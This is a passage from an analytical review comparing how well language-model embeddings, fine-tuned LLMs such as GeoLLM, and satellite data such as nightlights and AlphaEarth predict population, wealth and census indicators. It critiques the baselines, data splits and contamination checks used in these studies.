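| Model that produced the vectors | Population density | Asset wealth | Sanitation | Women's body mass index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GTE-large | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| GTE-Qwen2 7B | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
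| Llama 3 8B | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

BERT performs worst on every task. Replacing it with GTE-Qwen2 7B closes 60% to 75% of the gap with Llama 3, depending on the task. If Manvi and colleagues had used an embedding model of that size, their 65% gain over sentence embeddings would probably have been much smaller.

A gap remains between GTE-Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B even though they are almost the same size. Developers train embedding models further so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, and this may blur details such as a town's exact location. The two models were also pretrained on different text, and the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

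The scores aren't directly comparable with GeoLLM's. The score for body mass index reaches 0.95 here and never exceeded 0.63 in GeoLLM, but the labels are different. The researchers read every value from a gridded map and averaged 12 pixels around each location, which gives much smoother targets than survey results for single villages. They also had up to 80,000 training places. If these were spread over the inhabited continents, the nearest one to a test location would be about 20 km away on average, and the global comparison has no nearest-neighbours baseline to show how well nearby places alone would predict the values. The ranking of the five models is more reliable than their scores, because they all had the same text, labels and training places.

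Even the ranking may partly reflect vector length. A BERT vector of this kind has at most 768 numbers and a Llama 3 8B vector has 4,096. With tens of thousands of labels, the longer vector helps the linear formula predict better, even if the model stores no more geographic information. But Llama 3 also did better than BERT on areas of New York City, where the training set had only about 1,000 examples and longer vectors are less of an advantage. The R² for income was 0.62 with Llama 3 and 0.33 with BERT, and for education it was 0.74 and 0.48.

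### Other ways of describing a location

Sentence embeddings don't always beat methods that start from coordinates. In *Learning Administrative Boundary-Aware Location Encoders via Reverse Geocoding*, Sharma and Marin (2026) tested Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small, recent embedding model, on short addresses such as "Manhattan, New York, New York County, United States, North America". A small neural network trained on the resulting embeddings predicted population density with an R² of 0.69 and Californian house prices with an R² of 0.68.

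The address embedding was compared with four location encoders, neural networks that turn a latitude and longitude into a vector. The encoders had learned from satellite images, photographs, climate records or species sightings, so they too contain information from outside the task. On population density, two scored higher than the address embedding (0.81 and 0.80) and two slightly lower (0.69 and 0.65).

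Sharma and Marin then trained a new encoder to predict an address's embedding from its coordinates alone. On population density, this encoder scored 0.83, compared with 0.69 for the address embedding. It may do better because it receives the exact position, while an address that stops at the city is the same for every point in that city. The comparison isn't exact, since the encoder learned from a larger Qwen3 model than the one that embedded the addresses. The result still suggests that GeoLLM's list of nearby places, with distances, provides information that an address embedding can't.

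Richer map data can also predict some census figures well on its own. *CartoVec* (2026) predicts census figures for about 48,000 small areas of the United States, keeping test areas geographically separate from training areas. Raw latitude and longitude gave an R² of 0.44 for population density, 0.49 for median home value and 0.06 for median household income. Counts of OpenStreetMap features in each area raised the R² to 0.84 for density and 0.29 for income but lowered it to 0.43 for home value. CartoVec's own embeddings, learned from OpenStreetMap, gave 0.88 for density, 0.43 for home value and 0.73 for income.

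GeoLLM's XGBoost baseline has an r² of 0.27 on American population, which looks low next to the 0.84 from feature counts, though the areas and the measure differ. GeoLLM's prompt contains only ten places, so its prompt-only baselines show how much can be predicted from those places, not from OpenStreetMap as a whole. That is the right comparison for measuring stored knowledge, since GPT-3.5 was given the same ten places. Counting buildings and shops may be enough to make a population map of a well-mapped country.

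### Does a larger model store more?

GPT-3.5 beat Llama 2 by 19% and RoBERTa by 51% on average, and Manvi and colleagues conclude that the method scales well with the size of a model and its pretraining data. This is plausible, since Llama 2 learned from far more text than RoBERTa's 160 GB, and more text should mention more places. But the four models also differ in age, fine-tuning and how they give their answers, and OpenAI hasn't published GPT-3.5's size.

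GPT-2 averaged 0.12 and RoBERTa 0.45, a difference that model size can't explain because the two are about equally large. On world population density with 1,000 examples, GPT-2 was off by 2.69 on average, while always answering 5 would have given an average error of about 2.5. GPT-2 was fine-tuned in the same way as Llama 2, with more passes over the data, and unlike RoBERTa it had to write its answer as text. Manvi and colleagues tried other settings for GPT-2 without much improvement, so the fine-tuning settings may not explain its low score.

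Llama 2 had far fewer trainable weights than RoBERTa but did better on all nine tasks, so the number of trainable weights doesn't explain the ranking. Having more of them can even hurt performance when examples are scarce. With 100 examples, RoBERTa scored 0.00 on world population density, and its average error of 2.47 is what a model would get by answering near the middle of the scale every time.

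That zero probably reflects the training more than RoBERTa's knowledge. The researchers trained it for eight passes in batches of 16, so 100 examples gave only about 50 small updates. RoBERTa's scores with few examples are therefore a poor measure of what it stores. With 10,000 examples, it beat all the prompt-only baselines on every task that had enough data, reaching 0.60 on world population density against 0.53 for the best baseline.

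Later results don't show a simple relation with model size either. In the comparison of embeddings on global tasks, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher than the much larger Mixtral 8x7B on population density, asset wealth, sanitation and body mass index. The researchers attribute this to the multilingual text in Llama 3's training data. If they are right, the training text about a region matters more than the number of weights in the model.

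## Comparison with satellite nightlights

GeoLLM's last baseline predicts the same nine quantities from satellite images of light at night, without using any text. These images are free and cover every inhabited region. Manvi and colleagues included this baseline to compare language models with a well-established method.

### What the satellites measure

The images come from VIIRS, an instrument on American weather satellites such as Suomi NPP. One of its sensors, the Day/Night Band, can detect street lights. For each patch of ground about 500 m wide, it records the light coming from the surface in nanowatts per square centimetre per steradian. Researchers usually combine many nights into one image to remove clouds.

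People light the places where they live and work, and they tend to use more electricity as they get richer, so brightness rises with both population and economic output. *OpenHamoye* (2026), a mapping project for Nigeria, cites 2012 research that found a country-level correlation between brightness and GDP, with an R² above 0.7. Head, Manguin and colleagues (2017) cite an R² of 0.70 between brightness and wage income in Sweden and a correlation with household wealth in 37 African countries, but warn that nightlights generally do worse in low-income settings.

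Brightness alone doesn't show whether many people live in a place or a few people use a lot of electricity. Some bright places have hardly any residents. *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being* (Yeh, Perez et al., 2020) gives the example of southern Nigeria, where oil companies burn off gas in flares that look as bright as towns but don't indicate high wealth.

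Large cities are also a problem for nightlights. The American satellites that supplied these images before VIIRS recorded brightness on a scale that stopped at 63, so many city centres had the same value. VIIRS has a much wider range, but Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) note in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* that its pixels are too coarse to show differences between neighbourhoods.

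In the poorest regions, there is often too little light to measure, but the lack of light is itself informative. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, describes a study that used the share of unlit settlements around surveyed households in 49 countries to classify places as poorer, average or richer with 86.6% accuracy. However, nightlights can't rank two unlit villages, even if one is much poorer than the other.

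### GeoLLM's nightlight baseline

For each location, Manvi and colleagues took a VIIRS image 16 km on each side, the size that worked best across their tasks. At 500 m per pixel, this gives a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 brightness values. They trained gradient-boosted trees, the same kind of model as XGBoost, to predict each quantity from these values. ResNet, a neural network designed for images, needed many examples to do better than the trees.

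The trees received only the image, without coordinates, an address or place names. These are the squared correlations (r²) with 1,000 labelled examples, next to those of the network that uses BERT's sentence embeddings:

| Task | Nightlights | BERT embeddings | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population density, world | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Population, United States | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
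| Asset wealth, DHS countries | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Sanitation, DHS countries | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Women's education, DHS countries | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Women's body mass index, DHS countries | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Hispanic ratio, United States | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Home value, United States | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Mean income, United States | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
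| **Average** | **0.32** | **0.41** | **0.57** | **0.68** |

Nightlights do best on population, where they are almost level with Llama 2. Their average error on the world task is 1.38 points on the scale from 0.0 to 9.9, against 1.40 for Llama 2. For American population, the errors are 1.63 and 1.64. GPT-3.5 is well ahead of both, with errors of 1.13 for the world and 1.03 for America.

With only 100 examples, nightlights scored 0.54 on world population and Llama 2 scored 0.43. A few examples are enough to learn that brighter places have more people, whereas Llama 2 also has to learn the task and its scale. GPT-3.5 learned these better and scored 0.61. With 10,000 examples, Llama 2 scored 0.73, above nightlights at 0.68.

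WorldPop uses night lights in its population estimates, which gives the satellite an advantage on the world task, so GPT-3.5's lead there is, if anything, understated. The American figures come from census counts. Nightlights still scored 0.45 on them, well above the best prompt-only baseline at 0.27, so light predicts population even without that advantage. The drop in the nightlights score from 0.62 on the world task to 0.45 on the American one doesn't measure the size of the advantage, because Llama 2's score also fell, from 0.63 to 0.50.

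### Why nightlights predict some things and not others

Nearly every American ZIP code has electric light, so brightness is a weak predictor of home value. A house in a suburb of San Jose can cost several times as much as a similar one outside Cleveland with much the same street lighting, and nothing in the image identifies the city. The nearest-neighbour baseline, which uses only location, scored 0.59 on home value, compared with 0.14 for nightlights.

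Mean income is even harder to estimate from nightlights. Bright areas include rich business districts and poor inner-city neighbourhoods, and many wealthy suburbs are fairly dim. The strong national correlation between nightlights and GDP doesn't imply a similar one with mean income, because GDP, unlike mean income, is a total that grows with population. The ratio of Hispanic to non-Hispanic residents has no direct connection with light, but nightlights still scored 0.24 on it, perhaps because Hispanic Americans are more likely to live in cities.

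In the countries with DHS surveys, light is a better sign of wealth because many villages have no electricity. The surveys' wealth indices also count electricity and assets such as televisions, so nightlights measure part of these indices fairly directly. Nightlights predict women's body mass index much less well, because region matters most for it and an image of a dark village could come from any region.

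The BERT network has nearly the opposite strengths. Its input identifies the country or state, so it can learn that places there have similar values. That helps with home values, education and body mass index, but much less with population, which varies over shorter distances. To predict population from names, the network would need information about each town's size, and BERT's vectors don't seem to provide much of it. A nightlight image shows how far a town extends.

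The two methods are almost tied on asset wealth, where both kinds of information help. BERT embeddings have a higher r² (0.51 versus 0.49), but nightlights have a lower average error (1.42 versus 1.44).

This pattern suggests a baseline that GeoLLM lacks, nightlights combined with coordinates. It would probably beat either source alone on most tasks, so GPT-3.5's lead over this baseline would be smaller than its lead over nightlights alone. Manvi and colleagues expect language models to complement satellite data, but they didn't train a model on both.

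### Published satellite results on African wealth

Manvi and colleagues also compare GPT-3.5 with published satellite work and conclude that GPT-3.5 does better. With 10,000 training examples, about 3,700 of them from Africa, it reached an r² of 0.72 on asset wealth in Africa. They compare this with 0.56 for Jean, Burke and colleagues (2016), in *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty*, 0.71 for Perez, Azzari and colleagues (2017), in *Poverty Prediction with Public Landsat 7 Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning*, and 0.67 for Yeh and colleagues.

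These numbers come from different data. Jean and colleagues studied five countries (Nigeria, Tanzania, Uganda, Malawi and Rwanda) and report that their method explained up to 75% of the variation in local economic outcomes, so 0.56 is not their best result. Yeh and colleagues studied 19,669 villages in 23 countries, and their main result of 0.70 is slightly higher than the figure in the comparison.

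The tests differ even more. The 0.70 is for countries that the satellite model had not trained on. It is an average of scores calculated separately for each country and survey year, so it does not measure how well the model tells richer countries from poorer ones. The GPT-3.5 test used a random split, so most of its test villages were in the same countries as training villages. On that kind of split, the nearest-neighbour baseline reached 0.59 across all the DHS countries, which is higher than the 0.56 of Jean and colleagues.

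Later satellite work doesn't settle the matter either. Zheng and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote GeoLLM, trained a model on daytime images and 42,993 survey clusters from 34 African countries. Its r² was 0.68 when the training data included the target country and above 0.65 when they did not. With the target country included, the explained variance (R²) was lower, at 0.63, because some predictions ranked locations correctly but got their levels wrong.

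GPT-3.5's 0.72 is therefore in the same range as the satellite results, with no good evidence that it is better. The score is still impressive for a model that received no images and trained on fewer African villages than Yeh and colleagues used. Showing an advantage would require matching the satellite results on countries left out of training.

Yeh and colleagues' results also suggest that GeoLLM's nightlight baseline is weak. Their neural network trained on nightlights alone did almost as well as the one that combined them with daytime images. A much simpler method, which averages the wealth of villages with similar brightness, was nearly as good. A straight-line formula for predicting wealth from brightness did far worse, probably because wealth doesn't rise in proportion to light. GeoLLM's baseline, which uses trees, scored 0.55 on asset wealth with 10,000 examples. It covered more countries,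 so the scores aren't directly comparable, but nightlights can probably do better than 0.55.

How much this matters depends on the use. Yeh and colleagues considered a hypothetical cash programme for the poorer half of villages. Their combined model correctly classified 81% of villages as eligible or ineligible, compared with 62% for the linear formula based on brightness and 50% for random guessing.

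The public DHS data randomly shift village coordinates, which also affects every method that uses the data. Yeh and colleagues added further shifts, measured how quickly accuracy fell, and worked backwards to estimate that the original shifts had lowered their r² by about 0.07. Differences of a few hundredths between methods may therefore partly reflect how sensitive each one is to misplaced villages. GeoLLM's 16 km images almost always include the real village, whereas Yeh and colleagues' 6.72 km images miss it if the shift is more than 4.75 km.

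Nightlights are nearly useless for measuring how wealth changes over a few years. When Yeh and colleagues tried to predict changes between surveys, nightlights had an r² below 0.01 and daytime images 0.15. GeoLLM has a similar limitation, since its prompt contains no date and a fine-tuned model gives a village the same estimate for every year. Predictions from daytime images have improved. Zheng and colleagues' model, trained on full census data, explained 69% of the variation in ten-year wealth changes in Malawi and 46% in Mozambique.

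### With three or five labelled regions

Fine-tuning on 1,000 places isn't possible for a country that has figures for only a few provinces. In *GeoReg*, Ahn, Han and colleagues (2025) compared methods given only three or five labelled regions. The methods predicted regional economic output, population and the share of highly educated people for 229 districts in South Korea, 65 provinces in Vietnam and 25 in Cambodia. The nightlight baselines used each region's total and average brightness, and the study's version of GeoLLM was GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on addresses and nearby places.

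The scores are Pearson correlations, not squared. A correlation of 0.5 here is an r² of only 0.25, and a negative value means that the predictions tended to run the wrong way:

| Country and indicator | Nightlights, linear formula | Nightlights, XGBoost | GeoLLM | GeoReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, output | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| South Korea, population | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
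| South Korea, highly educated | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Vietnam, output | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Vietnam, population | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Vietnam, highly educated | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Cambodia, population | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Cambodia, highly educated | 0.81 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.48 |

GeoLLM beat both nightlight baselines on four of the eight tasks and lost to at least one on the other four. The results are noisy, particularly for Cambodia, where only about 20 provinces remain for testing and a correlation of about 0.4 can easily arise by chance in a single run. For example, two nightlight models given the same brightness figures scored 0.81 and 0.12 on Cambodian education.

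GeoLLM's typical error on the share of highly educated people in Cambodia was 9.16, while no other method's was above 0.3. Three to five examples were probably too few to teach GPT-3.5 the scale of the answer. Nightlights could fail in the same way with the linear formula, whose typical error on Cambodian population was 14.36, compared with 1.07 for XGBoost.

In GeoReg, Ahn and colleagues' own method, GPT-3.5 judges whether each of 26 features, such as brightness or distance to an airport, should rise or fall with the quantity in question, rather than estimating a region's value itself. A linear formula then combines the features, with each coefficient restricted to the sign GPT-3.5 chose. This prevents the formula from learning, from three unusual provinces, that brighter regions have fewer people. GeoReg had the best correlation of the four methods on five of the eight tasks and tied with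 GeoLLM on Cambodian population, to two decimal places. When labels are this scarce, GPT-3.5's general knowledge of how quantities relate seems more useful than its knowledge of particular places.

### Newer satellite embeddings

Nightlights are no longer the strongest satellite baseline. *AlphaEarth distinguishes cities but compresses urban variation* (Renninger, 2026) describes AlphaEarth, a Google DeepMind model that turns a year of radar and optical images into 64 numbers for each 10 m square of land. Anyone can download these embeddings and train a small model on them, as with sentence embeddings. *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (2025) reports that the AlphaEarth data for about 16,600 African survey clusters takes up 45.6 MB, compared with 51.5 GB for the equivalent images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission.

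The biggest improvement over nightlights is in predicting income. *Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space* (Gong, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) predicted median household income in small census areas of six American metropolitan regions. AlphaEarth reached an R² of 0.44, and two other satellite models, Prithvi and Clay, reached 0.31 and 0.21. GeoLLM predicted mean income by ZIP code, where nightlights reached an r² of 0.09, Llama 2 0.43 and GPT-3.5 0.55. The two studies used different areas and numbers of labels, so it is unclear whether AlphaEarth would beat Llama 2 on the same places, but it is clearly a much harder baseline to beat than nightlights.

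The score depends heavily on the city. AlphaEarth's R² for income was 0.66 in Seattle and 0.47 in Chicago. The score also depends on how visible the target is from above. AlphaEarth's R² was 0.74 for the share of commuters who drive alone, which is closely tied to how a neighbourhood is built, but only 0.16 for the share who cycle.

Gong and colleagues used a random split, which probably favours the embeddings. *AEF-Econ* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaEarth and nightlights separately on 36 Chinese cities. With a random split, the average R² was 0.635 for AlphaEarth and 0.426 for nightlights. Training on eastern, central, northern and southern cities and testing on western ones lowered AlphaEarth to 0.301 and nightlights only to 0.362. The average covers 14 quantities, including population, vegetation and brightness itself, so it doesn't measure economic prediction alone. Still,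 the results suggest that the simple link between light and human activity carries over to new regions better than the patterns a model learns from AlphaEarth.

AlphaEarth is relatively weak at estimating population. Hou and colleagues cite a study of 18 cities in which it needed extra data on shops, offices and other points of interest to estimate population with usable accuracy. In *Planetary Prediction Engine*, Ma, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in predicting an index of social vulnerability for American counties, which combines measures such as poverty and housing. AlphaEarth alone reached an R² of 0.45, compared with 0.59 for another set of Google embeddings designed to capture demographics.

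AlphaEarth was trained on English Wikipedia text linked to places as well as on satellite data, so some of what it encodes about a town may come from the same articles used to train language models.

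## Generated place descriptions compared with satellite images and web search

Researchers can also use a language model to turn each place into a reusable vector, as they do with AlphaEarth. They prompt the model about a place without fine-tuning it, turn its hidden states or written answer into a vector, and fit a linear formula that predicts wealth or population from the vector. Predicting another quantity requires only a new formula, whereas GeoLLM must be fine-tuned again for each one.

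### Vectors from hidden states

The Llama 3 and Mixtral vectors that did much better than BERT's came from LLMGeovec, the method in *Geolocation Representation from Large Language Models are Generic Enhancers for Spatio-Temporal Learning*. Its prompt combines the same kind of map data as GeoLLM's with a general instruction to identify geographic information about the location, and does not specify the quantity to predict. The researchers average the model's hidden states and fit the same kind of penalised linear regression that Gurnee and Tegmark used as a probe.

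The tests covered 14 quantities around the world. With Llama 3, the explained variance (R²) was 0.95 for air temperature, 0.93 for infant mortality and 0.86 for rainfall. The lowest score was 0.55, for monthly climate moisture. The score for nightlight brightness was 0.97, so vectors from a text-only model came close to reproducing satellite measurements. The smooth labels and the tens of thousands of training places made all these tasks easier.

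Adding map data to the prompt improved the predictions. For income in New York City, R² was 0.29 with the instruction alone, 0.48 with the address added, and 0.62 with the ten places added as well. The researchers call the address the most important part, whereas in GeoLLM the list of places mattered more. But the researchers always added the address before the list, so their comparison counts any gain from information in both as a gain from the address.

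LLMGeovec's vectors also did well against methods that need more expensive data. In India, they reached an R² of 0.66 for poverty, 0.96 for population density and 0.65 for women's body mass index, compared with 0.53, 0.89 and 0.56 for the best method using street-level photographs.

In New York, the strongest competing method used check-ins, points of interest and records of people's movements. It scored much higher than the generated descriptions on crime (0.64 against 0.39) and slightly higher on poverty (0.20 against 0.13). Joining the two sets of vectors raised the poverty score to 0.28 but left the crime score at 0.64, so descriptions of a neighbourhood's streets and shops apparently contain little about crime that the other data lack.

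### Language model vectors against satellite features

The same three researchers, Nie, He and Ma, then compared such vectors with satellite images in *Large Language Models as a New Modality for Generalizable Earth Data Monitoring* (2025). They predicted 25 global indicators, from temperature to poverty rates. Their main satellite comparison was MOSAIKS, a set of general-purpose image features.

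MOSAIKS picks thousands of small patches at random from satellite images. It slides each patch across the image of a location and records how well the patch matches on average, giving one number per patch. *Mapping on a Budget* (2025) chose MOSAIKS because it needs so little computing power. Users train only a linear model on its fixed features. LLMGeovec has the same structure, so comparing the two is a fairly clean test of which features contain more useful information.

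The language model vectors predicted the 25 indicators more accurately than MOSAIKS and needed fewer labelled places. Nie and colleagues argue that a satellite records only the physical appearance of a place, which makes social and economic conditions hard to estimate.

The size of the gap between LLMGeovec and MOSAIKS can't be judged from their developers' published scores, because the two methods were tested on different sets of locations. *A Generalizable and Accessible Approach to Machine Learning with Global Satellite Imagery* (2020), which introduced MOSAIKS, reports an R² of 0.62 for population density and 0.49 for nightlights, far below LLMGeovec's 0.85 and 0.97. The MOSAIKS test drew its locations at random from all the world's land. LLMGeovec's locations seem to follow where people live, since more than half are in Asia, which has about 30% of the land.

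The prompts also list nearby places with their distances, as GeoLLM's do, so the comparison is between satellite images and a language model given map data. *CartoVec* found that counts of OpenStreetMap features predict American population density well without any language model, so some of the advantage over MOSAIKS probably comes from the map data. Fitting the linear formula to the map data alone would show how much.

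### Wealth in 60,000 African neighbourhoods

In *Platonic Representations for Poverty Mapping* (2025, published in conference proceedings in 2026), Murugaboopathy, Jerzak and Daoud gave a language model only the name of a place, its coordinates and the year. They compared the text it wrote with satellite images and with text from a web search.

The data cover about 60,000 DHS survey clusters across Africa from 1990 to 2020. The target is each cluster's average household score on the International Wealth Index, which runs from 0 for a household that owns none of the listed assets to 100 for one that owns all of them. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) explains that these assets include a television, a car, a flush toilet and at least three rooms.

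The study has five pipelines:

- **Images.** A neural network pretrained on images from Landsat, an American satellite programme, turns a daytime image of the area into a vector. The image is 6.72 km on each side and combines several cloud-free views from around the survey year.
- **Memory.** A language model without search or other tools estimates the wealth index and justifies its estimate. An embedding model turns the text into a vector.
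- **Search.** An AI agent running on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, looks the place up on Wikipedia and the web, then makes its own estimate. The embedding model turns the text it found into a vector.
- **Joint encoder.** This pipeline merges the image and text vectors into one representation.
- **Ensemble.** This pipeline combines the signals from all the others.

For the combined scores, the researchers placed the vectors end to end and fitted a single linear formula to the result.

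They split the data in three ways. The random split trains on 80% of clusters and tests on the rest. The held-out-country split leaves out about a fifth of the countries, and the held-out-year split leaves out whole survey years. These are the R² scores when Llama 4 Maverick, a large Meta model, wrote the memory text:

| Source | Random split | Held-out countries | Held-out years |
|---|---|---|---|
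| Images | 0.634 | 0.446 | 0.569 |
| Memory | 0.668 | 0.440 | 0.609 |
| Search | 0.606 | 0.301 | 0.504 |
| Memory and search | 0.697 | 0.371 | 0.610 |
| Search and images | 0.740 | 0.463 | 0.659 |
| Memory and images | 0.765 | 0.527 | 0.700 |
| All three | 0.772 | 0.529 | 0.694 |

When places were split at random into training and test sets, text that a language model wrote from memory, given a place name, a date and coordinates, predicted wealth slightly better than a satellite image of the place. In countries left out of training, the text and the images predicted wealth equally well, although the paper's abstract calls the text surprisingly predictive there.

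Every source lost accuracy on held-out countries, so part of each random-split score comes from labels in the same country. That part could be large for the memory text, because the text identifies each cluster's country. The study has no baseline that uses only the country, year and coordinates, so it is unclear how much of the 0.668 came from stored knowledge.

The held-out-year test is easier than it sounds, because the training data includes the same countries in other years. It shows that the formula works for a new survey year, but it doesn't show that any of the sources can be used to track whether a village has become richer.

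Murugaboopathy and colleagues recommend mapping with descriptions that a language model writes from memory when resources are limited, because this takes only one model call per location. They report that these descriptions achieve 95% of the accuracy of descriptions and satellite images combined, but the figures in their table work out to 87% on the random split and 83% on held-out countries.

The paper also reports that larger language models did better, but its table doesn't support this. DeepSeek R1 is larger than Llama 4 Maverick, yet it scored 0.607 with one embedding model, against 0.641 for Llama. With the other embedding model, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.008. Text from the same model is very unlikely to be both quite informative and worthless, so something probably went wrong in that run.

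### Why the gain from combining sources matters

Combining the images with the memory text predicted wealth better than using either alone, so each contains information the other lacks. The R² was 0.634 with images alone, 0.668 with the text alone and 0.765 with both. About 0.10 of the variation in wealth is therefore predictable only with the images, about 0.13 only with the text, and about 0.54 from either. The typical error fell from 11.5 points on the 100-point scale with images alone to 9.2 with both.

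A gain from combining text and images doesn't prove that the text describes a side of wealth that isn't visible in the satellite images. Both could be rough measures of how urban a place is, and combining them could help because their errors partly cancel out. *Applying foundation model embeddings towards urban livability evaluation* (2026) found similar gains from combining several satellite embeddings, but cautions against treating them as clean evidence of complementary information, because the embeddings came from overlapping satellite data. Overlap is less of a concern in the African study, since a Landsat image and a paragraph of text have little in common as raw data.

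A simpler explanation is that the text identifies which country the cluster is in. An image of tin roofs and dry fields could come from a dozen countries with different levels of wealth. Adding the country's name to the images might have produced much of the gain, but the study didn't test this. The best evidence that the text adds more than the country's identity comes from the held-out countries, where memory text raised the score from 0.446 to 0.527 even though the formula had no labels from them.

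That result is uncertain, though, because its 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.72 and easily includes the score for images alone. The interval for images alone is only 0.43 to 0.46, which is oddly narrow for a test that depends so much on which countries are left out. The researchers probably resampled the data differently in the two cases.

The image model is also modest. It uses a single daytime picture per cluster, without nightlights, and the researchers didn't fine-tune it. They cite a 2023 model by Pettersson and colleagues that used images from several points in time and reached an R² of 0.60 on held-out countries, compared with their own 0.53 using text and images together. The comparison is loose because the two studies differ in data, labels and splits, but it's unclear whether text generated from the language model's memory would add much to the best satellite models.

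The text helped most where the images were poor. The improvement over images alone was largest in the 1990s, when on average only about three-quarters of the image pixels were available. Geographically, the gains were largest in South Africa, Somalia and parts of central Africa such as Chad, and small in Guinea.

### How similar the two kinds of vector are

Murugaboopathy and colleagues also wanted to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, converge on the same internal representation of the world. If this is true of wealth, a cluster's image vector and text vector should be close to each other once researchers put them on a common scale.

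The image and text vectors have different lengths, and their numbers mean different things, so the researchers used canonical correlation analysis. This method finds weighted sums of the image numbers and of the text numbers that rise and fall together as closely as possible. They fitted the weights on training clusters and used them to compare the two vectors of each test cluster. The median cosine similarity was about 0.60, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated.

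The researchers compared each cluster's image and text with mismatched pairs, which combined one cluster's image with another's text, from the same country and year where possible. The true pairs were clearly more similar, with a t-statistic of 313. The statistic is this large mostly because the test included thousands of clusters. It shows that the similarity is not due to chance, but the similarity could still be weak.

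A similarity of 0.60 is also weak evidence for a shared representation of wealth. Canonical correlation analysis finds what the two sources have in common and ignores the rest, so two very different representations can score well if they share a few strong patterns, which needn't be about wealth. The study treats images and text as linked only through a neighbourhood's wealth, but climate and city size also affect both. For example, a Sahelian village looks dry from above, and a model writing about it will probably mention drought.

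The researchers' results fit this explanation, since clusters near each other and at similar latitudes had more similar vectors. They say the evidence suggests partial alignment but don't claim it establishes the hypothesis.

### Memory against web search

Text from an agent that could read about places online was the weakest of the three sources on every split. Adding this search text to the memory text raised the random-split score from 0.668 to 0.697 but lowered the held-out-country score from 0.440 to 0.371. Adding it to memory text and images together changed the scores by less than 0.01 on all three splits. The search text seems to have added details that improved the formula's predictions in the training countries but made them worse elsewhere.

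Murugaboopathy and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled test of memory against retrieval, because the pipelines differ in language model, text length, retrieval process, noise in the results and later processing.

Most of the gap between memory and search on the random split came from the use of different language models. Llama 4 Maverick wrote the memory text that scored 0.668, while the search agent ran on the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano. When GPT-4.1 Nano was used for both, memory scored 0.622 and search 0.606 on the random split, and memory scored 0.362 and search 0.301 on held-out countries. Search didn't help even with the same model.

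The length of the search text probably affects its score too, because an embedding model has to compress everything the agent found into one vector. OpenAI's embedding model, which produced the scores above, accepts up to 8,192 tokens. MPNet, the smaller alternative in the study, accepts only 384 and probably cut off most of the search text. With MPNet, the search text's score fell from 0.606 to 0.478, while the score of GPT-4.1 Nano's memory text fell only from 0.622 to 0.591.

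Length can't explain everything, however. The researchers also embedded only the agent's justification of its estimate, a short text much like the one a model writes from memory. This text scored 0.557, below the 0.622 for the same model without search. Reading the search results apparently made the agent's account of the place less useful.

In the study's example of Manazary, a commune near Madagascar's capital, Wikipedia usefully gave an estimated population of 37,000 in 2001 and named rice as the main crop. The web search instead returned a description of the surrounding district, including its altitude. For Kanzenze in Rwanda, another example, one result was the approval sheet of a university thesis on gender equality.

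Even accurate search results may have added little. The agent's most common source was Wikipedia, which language models were almost certainly pretrained on, so the agent often looked up information the model already had. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) also found limits to web search. When chatbots chose to search, it generally improved their answers, but those answers were still worse than the ones they gave to prompts for which they chose not to search.

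Retrieval might still improve on stored knowledge. Most of the agent's runs ended after three search steps or fewer, and GPT-4.1 Nano is weak by the standards of late 2026. A stronger agent could look for a district's census tables or school records instead of the first page that mentions the village's name.

### Had the models read the survey reports?

The wealth scores come from published surveys, so a model's training text may have included some version of them. Murugaboopathy and colleagues think it unlikely that the text included the survey data, because users have to register to download them. But the DHS Program also publishes reports that anyone can read, with averages for each region of a country.

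The researchers could check directly for survey data in the text the search agent had found. They looked for the terms "IWI", "International Wealth Index" and "DHS", and 10.4% of the clusters had at least one of them. Without those clusters, the R² fell from 0.606 to 0.585. The researchers consider these scores similar, which suggests that most of the score came from other information. The check would have missed pages that repeat a survey's figures without naming the survey.

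Nobody can search a model's weights in the same way. The researchers instead checked whether accuracy changed with the year of the survey, as it might if some surveys were more likely than others to be in the training text, and found no clear trend. This is weak evidence that the surveys weren't in the training text, since a model trained on reports from every period would show no trend either. The researchers also point out that MPNet dates from 2020, but this doesn't help much, because the surveys run only up to 2020 and the language models that wrote the text are newer.

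Holding out countries doesn't show whether the language model is recalling published survey figures, because its pretraining text may still include survey reports on those countries. Regional averages from such reports wouldn't show which of two neighbouring villages is richer, but they could account for much of the difference between regions and countries. Recalling these figures would still count as stored knowledge, but it would be of little use in a country that has never had a survey.

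## Reading latitude and longitude from a model's hidden states

A model's description of a village contains only what the prompt brought out. Researchers can instead look for a map in the hidden states that the model computes as it reads a place name. Gurnee and Tegmark did this with Llama 2 in 2023, and later researchers have disputed what their probes show.

### From names to coordinates

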